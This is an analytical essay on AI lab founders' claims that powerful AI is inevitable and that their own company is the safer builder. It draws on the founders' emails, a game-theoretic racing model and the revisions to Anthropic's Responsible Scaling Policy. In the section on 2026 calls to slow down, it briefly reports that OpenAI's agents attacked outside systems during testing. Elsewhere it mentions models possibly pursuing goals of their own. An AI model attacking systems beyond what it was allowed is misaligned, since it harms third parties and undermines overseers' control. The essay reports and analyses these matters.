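Altman gave no reason for "almost definitely not", and Musk didn't ask for one. The claim is also only about stopping AI. Even if nobody can stop it for good, governments might still slow it by years, and Altman promised in the same email to "aggressively support all regulation". But a month later he told Musk that he would hold back a public letter on regulation until the new lab was under way. A letter from someone building the technology may carry more weight, but waiting also meant entering the race before asking for rules that might have made it less dangerous.

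The lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts have made many more of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. People in a legal dispute choose what to publish, so the selection isn't neutral, but the founders wrote these emails to each other, not to the press. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". If it won, he wrote, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had put the chance of DeepMind succeeding within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and wrote that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That habit is bad for someone deciding whether to race, though sensible in most businesses. In the worked example of the careful lab, overestimating the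 rival's risk by four points was enough to make the lab break a pledge it should have kept.

In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a new company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as people in every area). They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, but told Musk that the control he was demanding could make him the dictator. They also admitted that they hadn't challenged him on control sooner because they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions.

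These emails are fairly good evidence that the founders sincerely feared Google, since they kept saying so in private. They are also evidence, by the founders' own account, that money was already a competing motive in 2017. Neither point bears on whether Altman was right that AI would be built anyway.

### From Google to authoritarian states

Amodei's version of the claim concerns many developers rather than a single villain. In his account of why he founded Anthropic, he describes "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", in which all the others would keep working if one company refused. In a January 2026 essay, he called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Lockwood quotes the same essay's description of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities.

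Amodei bases his confidence on scaling laws, the observed regularity that AI models become more capable at a predictable rate as developers train them with more computing power. The regularity has held for over a decade, but it doesn't establish that anybody will pay for the computing power. For that, Amodei relies on the trillions of dollars at stake, which Quartz reported as the "trap" in the January essay. This is a plausible reason to expect that somebody will always want to build AI, though it applies to Anthropic as much as to anyone else.

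In September 2026 Amodei named governments as the rivals, writing that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This makes the premise harder to attack, because an American law could bind Google but not the Chinese government. But Amodei's own proposals suggest that China's progress depends partly on America's. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. He also wants to protect American models from theft and from distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. If theft and distillation matter that much, each advance at the American frontier also helps China. Amodei's plan to keep building while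 preventing this therefore depends on how well the controls work.

### Competitors who make the prediction true

The most obvious objection to the inevitability premise is that acting on it helps make it true. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Brockman to offer recruits more, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk now runs another competitor, xAI. The belief that Google would build AI anyway had led to several new competitors, all trying to move quickly.

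In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier by September 2026, and he thought the others would struggle to catch up. Neither company existed when Altman wrote that AI was going to happen anyway.

Defenders can reply that the new laboratories hired many people who would otherwise have done similar work at Google or Facebook. Google had the money and talent to continue alone, although nobody can test whether it would have. It seems likely that Google would have reached powerful AI without OpenAI, but much less certain that it would have done so as early.

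### What an extra team does to a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competitors affect each other's safety. Several teams race to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a certain level of skill and can go faster by skimping on precautions. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

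A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Each team picks a safety level, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus safety level wins. Suppose every team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, so it cares only about winning safely.

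If two teams both choose 80% safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of winning safely (0.50 × 0.80). If one of them drops to 79%, its chance of winning rises to about 51% and its chance of winning safely to 40.3%. So both teams keep making small cuts until they reach 50% safety, where a further cut no longer improves a team's chance of winning safely. The risk of disaster is then 50%.

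With four teams, the same process ends at 25% safety and a 75% risk. Each team now starts with only a one-in-four chance of winning, and its own safety matters only if it wins, so it loses less by cutting safety. A cut still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

Hostility has a similar effect. If each team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own, two teams don't cut safety at all, but four teams cut it to 50%, the same level as two bitter enemies. Armstrong and his co-authors found that, in general, more teams and more enmity can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

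They were surprised to find that knowledge can raise the risk too. If the two hostile teams can see each other's skill, the weaker team would abandon safety altogether to win, so the stronger one can keep its level of safety only as high as its lead. When each team's skill is a random number from 0 to 1, the average lead is a third, so the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. This complicates the plans of 2026 for shared measures of AI progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for such measures in November, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported, and OpenAI has started to publish one. Companies need such a measure to agree on limits, but companies that keep racing could use it to see exactly how careful they can be and still win.

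The model treats a careful laboratory as one more team. It leaves out Amodei's claim that Anthropic develops safety methods that rivals then adopt. If such methods require few resources and rivals do adopt them, an extra team could make the race safer. The model also assumes that every team understands the danger and would rather avoid it.

### Rivals who would welcome a pause

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks this last assumption is badly wrong. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejected the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company wishes it could go slowly but speeds up because the others do. He accepts that joining such a race would be wrong in the way littering is wrong. But he thinks too many players don't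 believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expects that if Anthropic announced a slowdown, these players would say "This is awesome!" and hire the people who wanted to stay at the frontier.

Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his fears left AI development. He expects that progress would slow slightly because some talent would be gone, but that the remaining companies would take the investment and hire many of the researchers. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but thinks this way of slowing it would be bad on balance. As the interview's introduction states, his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in the conclusion.

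Karnofsky's argument is strong against the idea that one company's pause would set off a general one. It shows less about whether the pause would do any good, which depends on how far behind the eager rivals are. A company a year behind the leaders needs about a year to replace them. His thought experiment also starts in 2025, when there were already several well-funded competitors, some of them founded by people concerned about risk, so it doesn't show what would have happened if those people had stayed out in 2015. And if Alberto is right about who was in front in September 2026, the chief executives of the two leading companies both said they wanted to slow down. The race between those two companies, at least, looked much like a coordination problem, although Karnofsky says the race isn't one.

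### How much a delay is worth

The claim that someone will build powerful AI does not settle when, and Amodei now cares a great deal about the timing. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. He still thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying the 2023 models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

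This is a fair reason for a laboratory to save its caution until caution is useful, but legislators and the public need time too. Amodei also wrote that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and in June he complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. Extra years would have been as useful to legislators in 2023 as they are now. Amodei would probably answer that legislators would have wasted them, since he found most policymakers hard to convince until the dangers were visible.

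Leaders' statements about whether a pause is feasible may affect whether it is. *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that public leaders may hinder cooperation when they describe AI as a winner-take-all contest. In the assurance game between two labs, each slows down only if it expects the other to, so a chief executive who calls a pause infeasible gives rivals a reason not to try one. Politicians can also use the argument. According to InfoCom, President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei could reply that he should say what he believes, and that false optimism would not persuade a hostile government. He would be right about hostile governments, but his American competitors proved easier to persuade.

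### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei wanted regulation modeled on aviation, with outside testing and government power to block dangerous models, but he did not ask for a slower pace. He thought stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon". In July employees published their Pacing the Frontier statement. Fewer than a quarter of the signatories on the copied list worked outside OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits Karnofsky's picture of an industry in which some companies worry much more than others, though staff elsewhere may have felt less free to sign.

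In September, Amodei took up the employees' phrase and wrote that the industry "must slow the pace". His two reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. Neither was a sign that competitors had become more willing to stop. Still, Anthropic acted alone on only the first of the three steps in his plan, embedded evaluators. The second was an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said this would need government support because parts of it were "legally challenging". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that a coordinated plan would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

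Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. In a longer reply he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, but that companies shouldn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as adding that no amount of "American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Taken literally, that rules out using a rival's speed as an excuse. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing", and Alberto reported that Hassabis also supported the proposal.

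Musk agreed less fully. He wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei had described, since the agents that alarmed him misbehaved while OpenAI was testing them.

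Both governments whose help the plan needed reacted badly. Trump turned down a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. This was predictable, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate while asking Washington to cut off China's chip supply. Later, the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Amodei's evaluators. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing out of a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public.

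### Conditional on others

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him calling this a "control rod" on AI that builds AI. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The gap is what one would expect from a company that thinks a long wait is valuable but not worth doing alone. Part of it may have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic calls its measures first steps and the 14 days are a trial.

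OpenAI's position in November was similar. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman complained that they were making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They wanted shared standards so that caution would not be a handicap, which is a weaker position than Altman's September line about competitive pressure. Both companies have also halted or postponed training on their own, so their caution doesn't depend entirely on what other labs do. But according to thezvi, neither has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

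Both leaders still believe that someone will build powerful AI. Amodei now thinks slowing it down is worth trying, but he has attached conditions to how far Anthropic will go. The Indian Express reported one of them in September, that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. How restrictive this condition is depends on the size of the American lead, which Alberto and thezvi both think is large enough to allow considerable caution.

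thezvi wants Amodei to answer a question that the blogger Scott Alexander put to him, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei says yes, then the behaviour of others is what keeps Anthropic building, and a binding agreement would remove its reason to continue. thezvi suspects that he would say no. In that case the inevitability premise was never the whole explanation, because Amodei also wants AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reported. It would bind all American companies at once, so none of them could oppose it on the ground that another American company would carry on. Amodei could still object that China might, or that a careful company can build such systems without losing control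 of them.

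## The claim that one's own company is the safer builder

Even if powerful AI is coming anyway, a founder needs a reason to think the world is better off if his company helps build it. Several founders have found that reason in the faults of an earlier company.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Amodei and his colleagues wanted to improve on OpenAI when they left it in 2021. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei regularly said "unlike Sam" or "unlike OpenAI" when giving updates in Anthropic's meetings.

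Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, and each later started a company that he presented as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023, after saying that an AI built to seek the truth might be the best path to safety. Sutskever left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which he promised to shield from short-term commercial pressure.

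Amodei had reasoned this way before he co-founded Anthropic. According to Hao, he argued at OpenAI in 2019 that the dangers of larger language models were no reason to hold back. He wanted OpenAI to scale up its models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, which would lengthen its lead. Altman agreed. When Amodei left, he kept much of the argument but changed his mind about which company should have the lead.

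The two men still distrust each other. In early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" in a leaked memo (Fortune, 2026). He apologised for the tone and said the memo, written within hours of a chaotic series of announcements, did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The same day, Altman indirectly criticised Anthropic in a remark about companies that abandon democratic norms. Yet many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position on safety limits, so the chief executives' opinions of each other may be a poor guide to how much their companies differ.

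### The symmetry objection

If five founders are equally sure that their own company is the safest at the frontier, at most one of them can be right. A founder with no evidence except his own conviction should therefore put his chance of being right at about one in five.

This damages the case of anyone who thinks their own company in particular has to win, but it does much less damage to the safer-hands premise, which only compares a company with its likely replacement. Suppose three companies carry risks of 8%, 12% and 20%, and that if one closed, the other two would share its place equally. The replacement would carry a risk of 16% for the 8% company, 14% for the 12% company and 10% for the 20% company. The first two companies are right to think they are safer than what would replace them, and only the third is wrong. With more companies, all but one could be right.

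The modest belief also justifies less. The 12% company is only two percentage points safer than its replacement, and it could lose that advantage by skipping a few tests. In the earlier example, where a lab carried a 12% risk after breaking its pledge, breaking it was worthwhile only if the rival's risk was at least 18%.

Founders may also mean different things by "safe". Musk's worst fear in 2016 and 2017 was that one man would control AI, while Amodei worries a great deal about systems that nobody controls. Each could be right, by his own standard, that his company is the safer builder, but the public would still have to choose between the standards.

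The usual reply to the objection is that some founders may judge better than others, and that outsiders can test their judgements. Most drivers think they drive better than average, but an insurer can check their accident records. Anthropic's founders had worked inside OpenAI for years, so they knew the company they were judging far better than Altman knew Google in 2015. But people who leave a company after a dispute are not impartial judges of it.

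It would be a mistake to let the companies test this claim themselves, and some evidence is unflattering to both. Each used severance agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it. OpenAI backed down in May 2024, when its agreements became public. Anthropic addressed its own only in July, after an outsider revealed them. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish then admitted that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission. He also said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it.

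Anthropic compares better on legislation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to sue companies before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It got five of its nine requested changes in full and three in part, then sent the governor a mildly favourable letter without formally supporting the bill. A harsh critic of this lobbying concedes that other AI companies behaved much worse. If that is right, Anthropic was safer than its likely replacement, which matters for whether the company should exist. But it was still less safe than it claimed to be, and that should affect how much anyone trusts its promises.

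### Anthropic's founding case

The company set out its reasons at length in March 2023, two years after it began. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) rests on the claim that safety researchers need to work on frontier models, which requires an institution that can build large models and puts safety first. The company gave several reasons for this:

- Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
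- Some safety methods only work on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles.
- Researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who can use them will be able to produce convincing evidence.

Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" between the risk of speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology in the name of safety and the risk of being so cautious that the most safety-conscious researchers would be working on systems "far behind the frontier". It said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only once the gap between Claude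 and the best public models had narrowed.

This is a good argument for being near the frontier but a weaker one for leading it, because a laboratory six months behind the leader could study most of the same behaviour. Anthropic added that research isn't enough, and that somebody has to learn how to build safety methods into real products quickly. That is a reason for a company to sell products, but it still doesn't need to sell the most capable model on the market.

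Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, found the essay "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk. In his published notes he objected that it did not discuss incentives. He argued that the company and its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic did mention that its concerns about the trade-off shaped its corporate governance, but only in a list. It was more candid about its forecasts, conceding that its belief in rapid progress might come from bias, since its staff work on AI.

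The essay also covers the possibility that nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, Anthropic wrote, its job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". Since the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, it said it should always act as though this might be the case until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. It's doubtful that the company has done so consistently. In December 2024 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, took an experiment on Claude as evidence that alignment was not going to be easy. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control the technology. Both statements can be true, since a hard problem may have a solution, but Amodei's confidence is far from the caution of the 2023 essay. His calls to slow down in 2026 are closer to it.

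Anthropic's other argument for being at the frontier is the "race to the top", its hope that rivals will copy it. Amodei has presented this as a way round the symmetry objection, telling Time that Anthropic wasn't claiming to be the good guys and wanted to pull the industry towards a place "where everyone can be the good guy". But the more this succeeds, the less it matters which company leads. If OpenAI and Google adopt everything Anthropic does, Anthropic's lead no longer makes the world safer, and safety is no longer a reason for Anthropic to cut corners to keep that lead.

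### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Several people believed that Anthropic had promised to stay slightly behind its rivals in what it released. The evidence for such a promise is mostly memories of private conversations.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote that Amodei had left him with the understanding that there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". He later deleted the post, but other people's copies preserve the wording. The date of the conversation isn't public. The writer Gwern then described a talk with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best" ones, waiting for someone else to move first. He wrote this account seventeen months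 later, in March 2024. A critic of Anthropic has since reported that Nishad Singh, another investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression, though this account is second-hand.

The public texts are weaker. The 2023 essay expresses a wish not to speed up progress, which Anthropic offered as a reason for not publishing research. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other organisations, and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Neither statement is a commitment about releases. In a 2023 pitch to investors, by contrast, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

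Anthropic's staff gave somewhat different answers. Hubinger wrote that before he joined, he never had the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. He remembered a "more amorphous" policy of thinking carefully about when to release. He added that the RSP had governed such decisions since September 2023, and that Anthropic would scale up within the RSP's limits. Other employees said privately that holding back had been a de facto priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. When an outsider asked Anthropic, the company reportedly replied that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art.

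The dispute began with Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. At the launch, Anthropic described the largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" (quoted in *Anthropic Releases Claude 3 Generative AI Models Claiming to Beat GPT-4*, 2024). Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) similarly says that Opus "sets a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding".

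Whether Opus meaningfully advanced the frontier is harder to say. GPT-4 was a year old by then, Opus did not beat it on every test, and a newer version of GPT-4 did somewhat better than the one in Anthropic's main comparison. Still, several users found Opus better for programming. If Anthropic's marketing was accurate, the company did what Moskovitz thought it had promised not to do. It may not have done so if the marketing was exaggerated, but then the marketing was somewhat dishonest.

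Later models are a clearer case. Within months of Opus, the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64% of the problems on Anthropic's internal programming test, against 38% for Opus. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the two companies dominating the frontier, which doesn't fit any reading of "second-best."

*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the company on economic grounds, arguing that a strong rival slows the leader down. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge what it liked, and investors would know where to put their money. With several comparable companies, investors can't tell which will win, so they split their investment, and future competition lowers the profits each company can expect. But investors have not behaved as though competition had put them off. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion, according to Attack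 of the Fanboy.

Other defenders think the people who felt misled had only themselves to blame. They argue that no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment would hold back its best product for long, and that listeners who wanted Anthropic to be different may have mistaken a remark about present plans for a promise. This argument has some merit, but Moskovitz and Gwern, who are very different people, independently reached much the same understanding. Anthropic's conduct at the time also fit that understanding, since it had held Claude back in 2022 and its first two public models were weaker than GPT-4.

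Most likely, Amodei described a real policy in terms his listeners found reassuring, then dropped it once ChatGPT had started the race he had hoped to avoid. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" and that, after the field had changed, it "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". That is a respectable reason to change plans. On Scanlon's principle, however, whether anybody wrote the assurance down matters less than whether Amodei knowingly led people to rely on it. If he did, he owed them at least notice of the change, and the critics who asked for it in 2024 complained that they hadn't received it. The lapse would then be an unannounced weakening, though the record is too thin to call it a breach.

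### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Amodei told his staff in an internal Slack message, obtained by WIRED, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that the money would enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and wanted some of it because without it, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier."

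Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, described the plan as an ethical reversal. The American Bazaar recalled an earlier CNBC report that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money, and Amodei had written in an essay that democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives so that authoritarians could not overpower them. He told his staff, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

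No public promise forbade the investment, so this isn't strictly a lapse. It is still the clearest case at Anthropic of a principle giving way to the need to stay at the frontier, and Amodei explained the reasoning himself in a message he didn't write for the public. But he had to persuade employees, many of whom had joined because of the company's principles, so the message is partly a sales pitch.

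He claimed that refusing the money would make it harder to stay at the frontier, which is weaker than claiming that Anthropic would lose its place there. Whether keeping this particular principle would make the company lose its position should be the easiest step in the argument to check, but his claim made it a matter of degree. A company can always use more capital, so the same reason would apply to the next investor.

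Amodei wrote that investors who might put money into future rounds gain some soft power, and he worried that it might be hard to raise the largest sums without agreeing to other things. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to them, and to "hold firm" if investors asked for more. A passive shareholder doesn't control a model, and Gulf money that Anthropic refused might well have gone to a competitor. But one of his main reasons for racing is to keep authoritarian governments from setting the terms, and he was now making Anthropic's place in the race depend partly on their money.

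### Did rivals become safer?

By December 2025, eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, which is the best evidence for a race to the top. Kaplan counts this as a success. According to Attack of the Fanboy's account of a February 2026 interview, he had hoped the RSP would inspire rivals to adopt similar measures. None of them made quite the same promise to pause, but many published long reports on how they would limit the risks.

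Imitation is only one possible cause. All twelve companies that have published a safety framework signed the Seoul pledge to publish one, which suggests that the pledge contributed a lot. Anthropic may deserve indirect credit, since governments can more easily ask companies for something that one of them has already done. In that case, the race to the top would have depended heavily on governments, and Anthropic might have been able to set the example from some way behind the frontier. Its public models were weaker than GPT-4 when it published the RSP in September 2023.

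Altman's promise to match Amodei on outside evaluators is a clearer case, since he probably would not have responded so quickly to a small research institute. So far, though, neither company has fully delivered.

Critics weigh these gains against the extra competition. When Claude 3 came out, commentators expected OpenAI to release its next model sooner to win back customers and prestige, but nobody outside OpenAI can show that it did. The founders' earlier work had larger and better-documented effects. Hao reports that GPT-3, which Amodei's team built at OpenAI, led DeepMind to put more resources into large language models and led researchers at Meta to ask for more resources too. Large investments followed only after ChatGPT. All this happened at OpenAI, so it doesn't count against Anthropic as a company, but it does count against the belief its founders brought with them that people who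 fear a technology can build it quickly and keep the benefits of the lead to themselves.

In 2022 Anthropic had a capable chatbot and held it back, a rare case of a frontier company doing what its critics wanted. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway, Google's leaders declared a "code red", and within months Anthropic was selling Claude. Amodei can fairly conclude that holding back alone did little to slow the others. But the episode is also awkward for the idea of a race to the top, since no rival followed Anthropic's costly example. The practices that did spread mostly involved producing documents, which costs a company much less than delaying a product.

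## Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

A year after holding Claude back, Anthropic made a written promise that could require a greater sacrifice. It would stop training stronger models if it could not protect the world from a dangerous one. Anthropic widened the exceptions in 2024 and dropped the promise in February 2026, largely because of what it expected its competitors to do.

### From a rule to a recommendation

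The first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic called it a "public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks, meaning disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said the framework "will evolve over time". In a bolded sentence on the second page, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Evan Hubinger quoted the sentence to a skeptic in 2023, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

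Version 1.0 had a narrow exception for the behaviour of other developers, which Williams and Freund found in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as one where "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help to stop it. The exception did not cover a competitor that was merely less careful than Anthropic.

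Anthropic said that a framework from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR, had "inspired our approach". Holden Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea. In its 2023 introduction to such policies, METR recommended a different escape clause. A company could keep scaling if it thought other developers' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had "exhausted other avenues for preventing these risks", including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR's clause covered more situations than Anthropic's but would have been embarrassing to use.

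In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still promised not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but it rewrote the exception. According to Williams and Freund, the company might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

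An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes the most notable changes under eleven headings, and the wider exception is not among them. Anthropic did not hide the change, since anyone who compared the two texts could find it, but this is close to an unannounced weakening of the document's most important promise.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the safeguards the company will maintain whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The first group includes its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Williams and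 Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

| Version | In force from | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for a stronger model | Exception for an "extreme emergency" |
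| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Whenever it lacked safeguards that kept risks acceptable | Exception if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | In two situations, both involving extremely capable models | Competitors' position decides whether there is a duty at all |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, with a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
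| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.0, with a new definition of an extremely capable model | As in 3.1 |

The rewrite also removed a duty that was close to applying. If a model crossed the junior-researcher threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below this threshold, but admitted that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that the model had crossed it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and turned the duty into an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic did promise regular public reports on risk, which may include some of the same information.

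### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 retains some of Anthropic's promises to delay and covers three scenarios. Two of them concern a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It then commits to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Waiting uses up the lead, so the pause can last about as long as the lead. That could be many months if the nearest rival were a year behind, but a six-week lead would probably not trigger the commitment, because the rival would have a comparable model soon.

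In another scenario, all the competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does. A sensible player in an assurance game would do the same. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every such competitor, so a single careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

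Anthropic's commitment is weaker in the remaining scenario, where a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt it, but "will not necessarily delay".

The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it has to explain this in a report that compares its safeguards with its competitors' and describes what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This is a weaker version of METR's clause, because Anthropic only has to list the alternatives it tried, whereas METR wanted a company to exhaust them before going ahead.

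Anthropic itself judges whether a scenario applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to "use our best judgment". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the decision. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This is a real check because the trust's members don't run the company. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release, and the outside firm that checks Anthropic's compliance each year looks only at procedure.

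Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both small. Anthropic can't easily find out how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their unreleased models are, and he didn't want the company to promise a costly pause on such poor information. This is a good reason to be cautious about promises that depend on competitors, but it is also a reason to prefer promises that don't, which were the kind he wanted to remove.

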